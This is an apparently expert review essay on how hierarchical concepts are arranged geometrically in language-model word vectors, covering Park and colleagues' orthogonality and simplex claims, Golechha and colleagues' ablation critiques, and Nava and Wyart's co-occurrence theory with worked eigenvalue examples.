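The critique's experiments are three ablations, each of which removes one supposed ingredient to see whether the result survives. All three reproduce figures from Park and colleagues' paper. The originals use lists of animals and plants that Park's group generated with ChatGPT-4 and checked by hand, because WordNet divides animals into less intuitive classes such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate". One figure shows the tokens as points in the plane that contains v(animal) and v(mammal). Mammals lie at the upper right, and other animals to the right but near zero on the vertical axis.

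In its emotion ablation, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* replaces the animals with words that ChatGPT supplied for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The words for joy include "mirth" and "bliss", and those for sadness include "anguish" and "melancholy". Golechha and colleagues ran the original code with the original settings and plotted the words for joy in the plane of "sadness" and "emotion". These words scattered around zero on the sadness axis. They argue that the words should have negative values there, because joy is the opposite of sadness. They add that a transformation which makes opposites look unrelated is a poor tool for studying models, since it "makes steering both ways impossible".

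The nonsense ablation uses five lists of about 100 unrelated things each, one of which begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". All five lists together serve as the parent, and one list serves as the child. The result looked much like the one for animals and mammals. ChatGPT wrote these lists too, so the words may not be random. A reader who instead drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary found the pattern less clear.

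For the third ablation, added in the longer version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues kept the animal lists but replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, which they then whitened. The same geometry appeared, and they infer that it does not emerge during training. They make a similar argument about simplices.

### Park's reply and the limits of the pictures

Kiho Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that the emotion plot contains no information about the joy vector, because Golechha and colleagues never estimated one. They estimated vectors for "sadness" and "emotion" and plotted individual joy words in that plane, but in the caption they described a right angle between v(sadness) and v(sadness) − v(joy). Park estimated the sadness and joy vectors from their word lists. He found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, an angle of 77 degrees,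 and a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference, which makes the angle described in the caption 47 degrees.

The cosine of 0.22 is ten times the typical size for random vectors, so it also counts against the claim that whitening makes everything orthogonal. The cosine of 0.68 adds little evidence, because any two orthogonal vectors of equal length would give 0.71. Neither number tests Theorem 8, which doesn't cover the angle between a concept and its difference from a sibling. The relevant prediction for emotions is part (b), that v(emotion) is orthogonal to v(joy) − v(sadness).

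Joy words lie around zero on the sadness axis, as the theory predicts. Theorem 4 requires an inner product of zero with v(sadness) for every word that is not about sadness, including opposites such as "bliss" and unrelated words such as "carburettor". Park's group also argues that some texts should make both "sad" and "joy" more probable, so the two need not be anticorrelated. One can still question whether this is a useful way to represent opposites, since subtracting v(sadness) makes sad words less probable without favouring happy ones. But the theory has a separate vector for the contrast, v(joy) − v(sadness), which should steer towards joy when added and towards sadness when subtracted.

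In the discussion of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reader pointed out another weakness in the pictures. Every mammal word is used to estimate both v(animal) and v(mammal), so mammals will land at the upper right whatever the words mean. The same is true of "toaster" and "penguin" in the nonsense version. The reader also inferred from the original code that the vertical axis is only the component of v(mammal) perpendicular to v(animal). If so, the axes would be perpendicular whichever two vectors were used.

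The theorem predicts that the tip of v(mammal) lies directly above the tip of v(animal). In the six-letter example, the uncorrected blegg vector puts the tip of "lant" only a third of the way along, and the increment leans backwards. A plot of individual words doesn't show this error and can look clear even when the angle is wrong. The emotion ablation therefore bears only on how to interpret a two-dimensional plot.

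The nonsense and random-matrix ablations are more convincing, mainly because of the algebra behind them and less because of their figures. In both, parent and child share words and the token vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the argument from averages applies and the right angles of Theorem 8 should appear. The random matrix is the cleaner case because it contains no trace of language, whereas the nonsense lists still use Gemma's trained vectors. Together with the algebra, it shows that the right angles in the first version of Park and colleagues' paper were not evidence of learned hierarchy, because an untrained matrix would have produced them too.

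The same doubt applies to part of the steering evidence. For their tests of Definition 3, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from all of its words and then measured the effect on the same words. In a random matrix of Gemma's width, a contrast vector of length 1 between two made-up categories of 150 words each would raise the log odds of one category's words against the other's by about 5.2 on average, close to the 5.1 they found for "plant or animal". It would leave contrasts within either category unchanged on average. Their largest rise, 14.4 for "scientist or contestant", is harder to explain this way, since two random categories of only 50 words each would give about 9. These comparisons are rough because whitened tokens differ in length. Results on words held out when estimating a vector are better evidence that it captures a shared meaning, since a vector built from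 part of a random list would not be expected to pick out the rest of the list.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. His group added several in a second version of the paper. In one of them, they randomly reassigned the vectors to tokens, and the words held out when estimating a concept's vector then had ratios near 0 instead of near 1.

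## The explanation from how often words occur together

Randomly reassigning a model's vectors to tokens removes any arrangement that depends on meaning. An arrangement that disappears after this shuffle must therefore come from something the model learned from text. Nava and Wyart argue that this could simply be how often words occur near one another. "Tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", and on average, words that are closer in WordNet occur together more often. In their theory, published in May 2026, this tendency is enough to arrange word vectors by hierarchy.

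### From word counts to word vectors

The theory applies most directly to word2vec, the 2013 method behind the "king" and "queen" analogies. This method gives each word one vector, and its only evidence about a word is which other words occur close to it. Let P_ij be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P_i be the frequency of word i among such pairs. If words occurred independently of each other, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from independence:

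M*_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)].

M* equals 2(R − 1)/(R + 1), where R is the ratio of P_ij to P_iP_j. It is 0 for two words that occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 for two words that occur together three times as often as that. It approaches 2 as R grows and is −2 for words that never occur together. When R is near 1, M* is almost equal to log R, an older measure called pointwise mutual information. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with connecting word2vec to that measure in 2014.

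Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, turned the connection into a formula. They replaced word2vec's training objective with a polynomial approximation, checked that the resulting vectors performed much like the originals, and solved for them from the statistics of the corpus. Training then amounts to finding a table W, with one row of coordinates per word, that minimises

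‖WWᵀ − M*‖².

Each entry of WWᵀ is the inner product of two word vectors, so training pushes the inner product of the vectors for "bird" and "fish" toward the M* value for those two words.

The solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector φ is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, so that M*φ = λφ for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Word vectors with d coordinates use the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as their axes, and word i has the coordinate

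φ(i)·√λ

on each axis. If one squares the coordinates of all words on an axis and adds them up, the total is the eigenvalue, so large eigenvalues belong to the axes along which the words spread out most. With enough axes the inner products reproduce M* exactly, provided that no eigenvalue is negative. The measured matrix does have negative eigenvalues, which no set of real vectors can reproduce, and Nava and Wyart drop them.

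### Co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet

Nava and Wyart assume that M*_ij depends only on the number of links between words i and j in the WordNet hierarchy, and that it is positive and falls as the distance grows. To check this, they took English Wikipedia as of November 2023, deleted every word that WordNet does not list as a noun, and counted pairs up to 16 places apart in what remained, with more weight for closer pairs. They then sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from zero to six links. The average M* fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted the curve

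f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d),

which shrinks by a factor of about 3.4 with each link. The table gives its values for the organism tree and converts them back into the ratio R.

| Links | Example | f(d) | Times as often as chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.97 | 120 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.57 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.01 | 1.01 |

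The strongest effect by far is that a word tends to recur soon after it appears. For two different words, their distance in the hierarchy has a modest effect on how often they occur together, and this effect is almost gone once they are three links apart.

The depth of the words' lowest shared ancestor, rather than the distance between them, might have caused the decline. Words a few links apart often share a specific ancestor such as "bird", while distant words share only a general one such as "organism". To check this, Nava and Wyart compared pairs whose lowest shared ancestor was at the same depth. M* still fell with distance within each group.

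The theory ignores differences between pairs of words that are the same distance apart in WordNet. Cats and dogs, for example, presumably come up together more often than most animals that are equally far apart. The published curve does not show how large these differences are. Its error bands show how precisely the sample determines each average, and with 5,000 pairs they can be narrow even if individual pairs vary widely. The tests on real trees address whether the averages are enough to shape the vectors of particular words.

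### How symmetry splits the tree

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a regular tree in which every word above the bottom level has two children. Swapping the plant and animal branches doesn't change any distances in this tree, so M* stays the same. Therefore, if a list of numbers is an eigenvector of M*, swapping the two branches' entries also gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The sum and the difference of the two lists are eigenvectors too, unless they are zero. Swapping the branches leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference.

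For any one exchange, one can therefore choose eigenvectors that each either stay the same or change sign. An eigenvector that changes sign must be zero for every word the exchange leaves in place, because only zero equals its own negative.

To cover all the exchanges, start at the bottom of the tree. An eigenvector that changes sign when "flower" and "tree" trade places is zero for the other five words, and the same goes for "bird" and "fish". One can choose the remaining eigenvectors so that neither of these exchanges affects them, and so that exchanging the plant and animal branches either leaves them the same or reverses their sign. This gives two kinds of eigenvector:

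- A scaling mode has the same value for all words at the same level, so it contains no information about branches.
- A split mode belongs to one word that has children. It has opposite values on the two branches below that word and is zero everywhere else.

The organism tree has three scaling modes, one for each level. It also has two split modes for "organism", which has two levels below it, and one each for "plant" and "animal". This makes seven modes in total, the same as the number of words.

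Theorem 2 orders these modes by eigenvalue. Because f is positive, every entry of M* is positive, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign for every word. A split mode has both signs, so the leading eigenvector must be a scaling mode. Because f also decreases with distance, the leading split mode for each word is positive throughout one branch and negative throughout the other.

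Broad splits come before fine ones because their largest eigenvalues are at least as large. The largest eigenvalue among a word's split modes is the maximum of vᵀM*v over all lists v of length 1 that have the required form. For "plant", the only possible list sets "flower" against "tree". For "organism", one possible list sets "plant" against "animal" and ignores the words below them. This list gives the same value because "plant" and "animal" are also siblings. Lists for "organism" can also include the four lower words, so the maximum for "organism" is at least as large as the one for "plant". The same comparison works at every level of a larger tree.

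None of this depends on f being exponential. Nava and Wyart extend the result to trees in which every word has the same number of children, three or more. WordNet is much less regular, and they treat its branches as distorted versions of the ideal case.

### The organism tree worked through

With the fitted curve, the eigenvalues of the seven-word tree take only a few lines to calculate. The mode that sets "flower" against "tree" has the eigenvalue

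f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80,

and so does the mode that sets "bird" against "fish". For the split at "organism", one pattern contrasts "plant" with "animal", and another contrasts the two plants on the bottom level with the two animals. The distances between the words make these patterns interact, as described by a matrix with rows (1.80, 0.74) and (0.74, 2.11). Its eigenvalues are 2.71 and 1.20. The three scaling modes come from a matrix with rows (1.97, 0.81, 0.33), (0.81, 2.13, 0.88) and (0.33, 0.88, 2.16), whose eigenvalues are 3.47, 1.73 and 1.06.

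| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower, tree | bird, fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39, 0.39 | −0.39, −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| 1.73 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35, −0.35 | −0.35, −0.35 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.32, −0.32 | 0.32, 0.32 |
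| 1.06 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.22 |

The first axis has the same sign for all seven words, with lower values for those on the bottom level. The second separates plants from animals, and the third and fourth separate the siblings on the bottom level. The fifth separates the most general word from the most specific ones. Its eigenvalue is only slightly below the 1.80 of the third and fourth axes, so a small change in the word counts could move it ahead of them.

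An axis's eigenvalue depends on how many words are spread along it as well as how far apart they are. The plant–animal axis has a larger eigenvalue than the flower–tree axis (2.71 versus 1.80) because six words are spread along it and only two along the other, even though its two sides are closer together. The coordinate of "flower" is 0.39 × √2.71 = 0.64 on the plant–animal axis and 0.71 × √1.80 = 0.95 on the flower–tree axis, so "flower" is 1.3 away from "bird" on the first axis and 1.9 away from "tree" on the second.

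Some of the right angles in Park and colleagues' Theorem 8 follow directly from this symmetry. "Animal" is one link from both "bird" and "fish", so

animal · (bird − fish) = f(1) − f(1) = 0,

where each word stands for its vector. This is the right angle between a parent and the contrast between its children. "Plant" is also equally far from "bird" and "fish", so the difference between "animal" and "plant" is at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "fish" as well. Both results are exact and hold for any f.

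The central right angle, between a parent and the increment to its child, does not hold for single words. The inner product of "animal" with "bird minus animal" is f(1) − f(0) = −1.39, so the angle is 127 degrees. If the vector for the concept of an animal is instead the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish", the angle between it and the increment to "bird" is about 92.5 degrees. Nava and Wyart also find angles close to 90 degrees when they apply Park and colleagues' own estimator to vectors built from the fitted curve. However, the averages for the parent and the child both include "bird", and shared words push the angle towards 90 degrees even in a vocabulary without meaning. Word statistics are therefore sufficient to produce the pattern, but this calculation does not show how much of it they account for.

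### Tests on trees of fifteen words

Nava and Wyart chose the organism tree as an illustration, partly because its words are common. For their main test, they sampled many trees from WordNet. They started with 17,566 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and reduced them to 11,735 words with one WordNet sense each. From these they drew binary trees of depth 3, which have one word at the top and two, four and eight words on the levels below. Only 21 words have enough suitable descendants to be at the top of such a tree, and Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees for each.

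For every tree they computed one Gram matrix from f and another from the actual vectors of the 15 words, and then compared the leading eigenvectors of the two. Comparing them one by one would not work, because the theory predicts groups of equal eigenvalues. If "flower against tree" and "bird against fish" have the same eigenvalue, any mixture of the two is an equally good eigenvector, and small irregularities in the data decide which mixture appears. The plane that contains both patterns is much more stable. Nava and Wyart therefore compare the subspaces spanned by the first k eigenvectors of each matrix, using the measure

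g(k) = (1/k) · ‖U_kᵀV_k‖²,

where the columns of U_k are the k measured eigenvectors and those of V_k the k predicted ones. The formula squares every inner product between a measured and a predicted eigenvector, adds up the squares and divides by k. The result is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random subspace. To summarise a tree in one number, they add up the differences between g(k) and k/15 for all k from 1 to 15. The total is 0 at chance level and 7 for a perfect match.

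The main control is a shuffled-token baseline, which randomly reassigns vectors to words across the whole set but leaves the predicted tree unchanged. A stricter control keeps the 15 vectors of each tree together and shuffles only their positions within it. This matters because the words of one tree may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to its branches, and shuffling within the tree preserves that similarity.

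The vectors derived from Wikipedia aligned with the prediction much better than either control, in trees under both "organism" and "cognition". The advantage over the shuffled-token baseline held across the eligible top words. Replacing the exponential curve with a power law gave similar results. Using trees of depth 2, which have only seven words each, raised the number of eligible top words from 21 to 144, and for most of them the Wikipedia vectors still aligned better than the stricter control.

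This part of the evidence is weaker than the label "word2vec" suggests, because Nava and Wyart calculated the vectors from the leading 2,048 eigenvectors of M*, the matrix to which they had fitted f, instead of training word2vec. The good match shows that the average decline with distance is strong enough to appear in individual trees, which was in doubt, but it doesn't show whether a learning algorithm would find the pattern.

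Gemma 2B is a more independent test because Google trained it on three trillion tokens to predict the next token. Its whitened unembedding vectors also aligned with the prediction much better than the shuffled vectors did. For the organism tree, the leading axis was again a scaling mode, followed by the split modes.

Golechha and colleagues' objections do not apply to this result. Whitening does not explain the alignment, which stayed well above both controls when Nava and Wyart subtracted the mean vector without whitening. High dimension alone can't explain it either. If 15 vectors of equal length were all at right angles, every direction in the space they span would have the same eigenvalue, and nothing would favour the split between plants and animals. Shared word lists play no role because each position in the tree has the vector of a single word, so a parent shares no data with its children.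 The alignment is therefore better evidence than the right angles that Gemma's unembedding vectors reflect the hierarchy.

The match between Gemma's vectors and the statistical theory is weaker evidence about the cause. Theorem 1 gives the same kinds of eigenvectors for any function of distance in the tree, so any set of vectors whose similarity falls with that distance should match the theory's predictions well. A model that represented hierarchy for some functional reason would have such vectors too. Nava and Wyart write that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their results show that a functional explanation is unnecessary for word vectors built from M*. For Gemma, they show only that its vectors match the theory's predictions. The alignment was much weaker in middle-layer activations from Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, though still above the controls.

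### Analogies, months and removed sentences

The hierarchy theory is the third in a series that derives the geometry of word vectors from how often words occur together. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) considered words with discrete attributes, such as being male or female and royal or not. If the attributes control which words occur together, the differences "king minus man" and "queen minus woman" are equal. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), including Nava and Wyart, did the same for continuous attributes such as the time of year. They noted that the hierarchical geometry found by Park's group was still unexplained.

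The argument for months is similar to the one for trees. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. Moving every month forward by one place therefore leaves M* unchanged, just as exchanging two branches does in a tree. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry are waves, and the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The slowest pair is a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, and together they place the twelve months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found this circle in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of a large language model. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't repeat, and they found that too.

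They also ran an experiment on how co-occurrence could produce such patterns. They erased all the entries for pairs of months from the M* matrix for 25,000 words of Wikipedia. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions built from the altered matrix still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" because it is also a verb.) The inner products between the months were also close to the erased values.

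The order of the months survives erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the order can still be recovered from how the months occur with other words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover it, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. If N words depend on the season, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, so erasing the 144 entries is a small disturbance that hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. Korchinski and colleagues discuss a similar observation for analogies, which survive the removal of the word pairs involved.

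This makes the co-occurrence theory more plausible for hierarchies, because "sparrow" and "animal" would not have to appear together often, as long as both appeared near words such as "nest" and "feed". It also makes the theory harder to test, since removing the sentences that mention both a category and its members may change very little. Nava and Wyart's robustness checks vary the controls, the shape of f, the size of the trees and the vectors, but they do not remove any text. Retraining a language model on text with altered statistics would test more directly what causes the geometry in models like Gemma.

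### Learning broad distinctions first

An older theory derives a similar geometry from facts about things instead of word counts. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) aims to explain why children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones. It studies a network with one hidden layer. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as that it can fly. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the network is linear and simple enough to solve exactly.

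The solution depends on the singular value decomposition of the table that links items to properties. The decomposition breaks the table into separate patterns, each of which pairs a group of items with a group of properties and has a strength s. Saxe and colleagues generated data by letting properties pass down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations. The resulting patterns matched the branches of the tree, and the broader distinctions had larger values of s. If the network starts with small random weights, it learns a pattern of strength s in a time of about

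t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε),

where τ sets the overall speed of learning and ε is the small initial strength of the pattern. Apart from the logarithm, doubling s halves the time, so the network separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. A network with no hidden layer needs about τ · ln(s/ε), which is nearly the same for all patterns. The order of learning therefore comes from the combination of hierarchical data and depth.

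The theory also explains mistakes the network makes during training. After the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but before it separates birds from fish, it predicts to some degree that salmon can fly, because canaries can. The error disappears once the network learns to tell birds from fish. The network without a hidden layer never makes such errors.

Saxe and colleagues' account allows degrees of category membership, but Park and colleagues' does not. Under Park and colleagues' Theorem 4, every animal token has exactly the same inner product with the animal vector. In Saxe and colleagues' linear network, an item's position along the bird–fish axis measures how typical it is, so a sparrow can be further along than a penguin because it shares more properties with other birds. Positions also vary in Nava and Wyart's seven-word tree, where "plant" is at 0.74 on the plant–animal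 axis and "flower" is at 0.64. Such differences in degree may help explain why the tokens of a category in Gemma scatter around the upper value that Theorem 4 assigns to all of them.

Neither theory describes how a language model trains. Saxe and colleagues' network learns from a table of correct answers about each item, which a language model does not have. Nava and Wyart work with text, but their theory covers only the vectors at the end of training and has no equivalent of the formula for t. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* applies Saxe and colleagues' analysis to a simplified model that predicts the next token. The exact solution requires a squared-error loss, but language models train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The choice of loss matters because the simplified model learns all its patterns at the same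 time when trained with a weighted version of the squared error.

### Ambiguous words and long contexts

Nava and Wyart acknowledge that extending their theory to the training of transformers, the type of network used for language models, is still an open problem. Their theory also leaves out ambiguous words. "Crane" means both a bird and a machine, so it has two places in WordNet but only one unembedding vector, and f cannot assign it a single distance from "sparrow". Many common nouns have several senses, so the sampled trees suit the theory better than the vocabulary as a whole would.

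Unlike static word vectors, a transformer can use the surrounding text to determine which sense of a word is meant. Karkada and colleagues observed that when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the vectors for the months came closer to forming a circle with each successive layer. Counts of how often pairs of words occur together do not explain how the layers do this.

Long contexts pose a further problem. Almost every passage of several hundred words is unique, so it has only one next token in the training data, and two passages with similar meanings may have different next tokens. *Beyond Co-occurence*, a study of early training, recreates the problem with inputs that share attributes but all require different answers. Early in training, inputs with shared attributes had similar vectors even though they had no answers in common. With enough capacity and training time, the vectors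 moved apart until all were equally distant. The experiment concerns the vectors a model computes from its input, while Nava and Wyart's main results concern unembedding vectors. The results suggest that shared next tokens are not the only source of semantic geometry, and that some of this geometry may depend on when training stops.

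## Whether categories form simplices

The right angles relate a concept to its parent. Park and colleagues also make a claim about how the members of one category, such as mammal, bird and fish, lie relative to one another. Each member has a concept vector, which marks a point in the space. Their Definition 7 represents the whole category by the convex hull of these points, the set of all weighted averages

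α₁v(mammal) + α₂v(bird) + α₃v(fish),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The convex hull of a finite set of points is a polytope, a solid with flat sides. It is a simplex if each member after the first adds a dimension. Three points on a line do not form a simplex, and neither do four points in a plane.

### The condition for a simplex

Definition 7 also assigns a polytope to unnatural lists such as {dog, sandwich, running}. Park and colleagues therefore restrict Proposition 9 to categories whose members the model can control freely. The members must be mutually exclusive, and every way of dividing probability among them must have a context vector that produces it. They prove that the concept vectors then form a simplex.

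An example with three tokens shows why free control rules out a line. Suppose the unembedding vectors of "cold", "mild" and "hot" lie on a line at equal intervals. The score of "mild" is then always the average of the other two scores, so

P(mild) = √(P(cold) · P(hot)).

If the vector for "mild" lies on the line between those for "cold" and "hot", no context can make both "cold" and "hot" more probable than "mild", even though they should be in a text about the two taps on a washbasin. Moving "mild" off the line creates a triangle and removes this restriction. Moving the context vector within the triangle's plane, at right angles to the side between "cold" and "hot", then changes the probability of "mild" without changing the odds between the other two.

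The condition excludes less than it seems to. By Theorem 4, a concept vector has the same positive inner product with each of its own tokens and an inner product of zero with all others. Suppose that

c₁v(mammal) + c₂v(bird) + c₃v(fish) = 0.

Suppose c₁v(mammal) + c₂v(bird) + c₃v(fish) = 0. Taking the inner product with any mammal token leaves c₁‖v(mammal)‖² = 0, so c₁ = 0. Using bird and fish tokens in the same way gives c₂ = c₃ = 0. The three vectors are therefore linearly independent and form a simplex. This argument does not depend on free control, and it also applies to {dog, sandwich, running}. If perfect concept vectors exist, any list of mutually exclusive categories forms a simplex, whether or not the categories belong together.

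### Where the tokens land

Corollary 10 makes a stronger prediction about individual tokens. When every whitened token vector is projected onto the plane spanned by the differences between v(mammal), v(bird) and v(fish), all mammal tokens should land on one point, all bird tokens on a second and all fish tokens on a third, with the rest of the vocabulary at zero. If the three concept vectors are at right angles and equally long, these points are the corners of the triangle formed by the projected concept vectors, and an unrelated token such as "carburettor" lands at its centre. If the concept vectors instead have cosines of 0.2 with one another, each category's tokens should land 25 per cent farther from the centre than the corners are.

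Park and colleagues show two three-dimensional projections of Gemma 2B's vocabulary. In one, the words for mammals, birds and fish cluster near the corners of a triangle, and the projection of v(animal) is perpendicular to it. The other adds reptiles, and the four groups cluster near the corners of a tetrahedron. The words in each group scatter around its corner instead of meeting at a single point, as Park and colleagues expected of inexact representations. The clustering is less surprising than it looks because they fitted the concept vectors to the same words that the projections show.

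### Why almost any vectors have corners

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues object that random categories form simplices too. Two points determine a line, and a third point chosen at random in a plane has no chance of landing exactly on it. Likewise, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, each new random vector falls outside the flat subspace through the previous ones, because a subspace with fewer dimensions has no volume in that space. Any random set of up to 2,049 vectors therefore forms a simplex.

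Golechha and colleagues put the argument in terms of convex hulls. The hull of fewer than 2,048 vectors has no volume in Gemma's space, so a random vector has probability zero of falling inside it. Even a much larger number of corners makes little difference. If a point z is a weighted average of corners xᵢ, then

‖z‖² = Σ αᵢ(xᵢ·z),

and since an average can't exceed its largest term, at least one corner must satisfy xᵢ·z ≥ ‖z‖². For vectors of similar length, this requires a cosine close to 1, whereas the cosine between random vectors in this space is typically about 0.022. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi on how many random corners it would take before another random point was likely to fall inside. For 2,048 dimensions, the number has more than 300 digits.

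Their experiments agree with the argument, since both the nonsense lists and the untrained matrix produced simplices.

Finding that concepts form the corners of a shape is therefore almost no evidence about what a model has learned. For example, if the vectors for the twelve months lie exactly on a circle, they form a flat polygon with twelve corners. If each vector also has a small random component outside the plane of the circle, they form an eleven-dimensional simplex. Calling them a simplex is correct, but it leaves out the order of the months, which is the interesting part.

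### Fitted words and held-out words

The gathering of tokens at the corners is a more demanding property, but a meaningless category can have it too if the plotted words are the ones used for the estimate. Suppose a category consists of m random tokens in n dimensions, after whitening, and its concept vector v is their average. Each token contributes to the average, so its own inner product with v is large. The ratio v·g(y)/‖v‖² has a mean of about 1 for the tokens in the list and 0 for all others, with a standard deviation of about

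√(m/n)

in both cases. For 100 tokens in 2,048 dimensions this is 0.22, so the two groups hardly overlap. It rises to 0.38 for 300 tokens and 0.70 for 1,000. Three random lists of 100 tokens would thus give a nearly regular triangle with sides of about 6.4, and the tokens would scatter around their corners by about 1 in each direction. Park and colleagues' own estimator also looks for directions in which the fitted tokens have little spread, so it should make such clusters tighter still.

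Words left out of the estimate provide a real test. Their ratios were near 1 for most WordNet categories and fell to near 0 when Park and colleagues shuffled Gemma's vectors among the tokens. This is good evidence that the words of a category share a direction in Gemma 2B. It doesn't fully test Corollary 10, because the comparison is with random words, and a held-out word for a bird could be close to 1 on the bird vector and also have a sizeable value on the mammal vector. One could test the corners by fitting the vectors for mammal, bird and fish on some of the words and checking whether the remaining words are nearest the right corner.

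### The lengths of the sides

Proposition 9 does not require the sides of a simplex to be equal. Equal sides would mean that a mammal is as far from a bird as from a fish. The sides can turn out unequal, but equal sides would prove little, since the random lists above also give nearly equal sides. Unequal sides can also be misleading. The average of 50 random tokens has a length of about 6.4, and the average of 200 about 3.2, because averaging more tokens cancels more of their differences. The distance between two categories would then range from 4.5 to 9.1 depending only on the sizes of the lists.

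Once the lists are of equal size, unequal sides give information about the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart's theory predicts equal sides among siblings, because any two children of one parent are two links apart in the tree and should have the same inner product. The words "bird" and "fish" share one parent, and "flower" and "tree" share another. On the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to Wikipedia, "bird" is 1.90 from "fish" and 1.98 from "flower". The four words form an almost regular tetrahedron, and the hierarchy appears only as a 4 per cent difference between its sides.

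Languages provide a case outside WordNet. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) examines vectors for whole languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to the vector for their family, such as Germanic. Any three or four vectors would be expected to form these shapes. The distances between the vectors are more informative because they follow how similar the languages are, which would not happen with random vectors or a perfectly regular simplex.

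### The angle between siblings

The increments from a parent to its children have a characteristic angle. Let the parent's vector be the average of k children's vectors, and let dᵢ be the increment to child i. The increments then add up to zero. If they are equally long and evenly spaced, taking the inner product of their sum with d₁ gives

0 = ‖d₁‖² + (k − 1)(d₁·d₂),

and so the cosine between any two increments is

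−1/(k − 1).

For two children, the cosine between increments is −1, so they point in opposite directions. For three it is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. Even if the increments are unevenly spaced, the average cosine over all pairs is still −1/(k − 1) as long as they have equal lengths. An average of −0.5 for mammal, bird and fish therefore follows from the parent being their mean and is not evidence about meaning. Differences between the pairs are evidence about meaning. If mammal and bird had a cosine of −0.3, they would be closer to each other than either was to fish.

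A parent vector estimated from the pooled words of equally large child categories is close to the mean of the child vectors, even after shuffling, because the parent and children share the same words. If the parent and children are instead estimated from separate sets of random tokens, the parent is nearly orthogonal to every child. Subtracting the parent from each child then gives the resulting increments a common component, which makes the cosine between any two of them positive. With k children, this cosine is 1/(k + 1) if the parent's word list is as long as all the children's lists combined.

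| Children | Parent is the mean of the children | Parent and children from separate random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 (180°) | 0.33 (71°) |
| 3 | −0.5 (120°) | 0.25 (76°) |
| 4 | −0.33 (109°) | 0.20 (78°) |
| 6 | −0.2 (102°) | 0.14 (82°) |

If a model's animal words share a strong common direction, separate word lists should yield similar parent vectors, and the cosine should stay well below the values in the last column. The sign of the cosine is therefore a useful test only when parent and child don't share words.

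### Neural collapse

The cosine −1/(k − 1) also appears in research on classifiers, for a different reason. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, credit Papyan and colleagues with the discovery in 2020 of what is now known as neural collapse. It occurs when a network has enough capacity, the K classes are equally common and training continues until the loss is close to zero. The last-layer vectors of all examples in a class then converge to one point. Once centred on their common mean, the K points have the Gram matrix

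I − (1/K)11ᵀ,

up to an overall scale, where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a table of ones. Each point has an inner product of 1 − 1/K with itself and −1/K with every other, so the cosine is −1/(K − 1) and the points are the corners of a regular simplex. Cars end up as far from trucks as from dogs. A perfectly regular simplex of all classes thus contains no hierarchy at all.

Next-token prediction differs from this setting because several words can follow the same context. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extend the theory to such cases in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They make a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, enter 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 if it doesn't, and subtract each column's average. In the limit of long training, the main patterns in this table approximately determine the directions of the word and context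 vectors. If each context has exactly one next word and each word follows one context, the vectors form the regular simplex of neural collapse.

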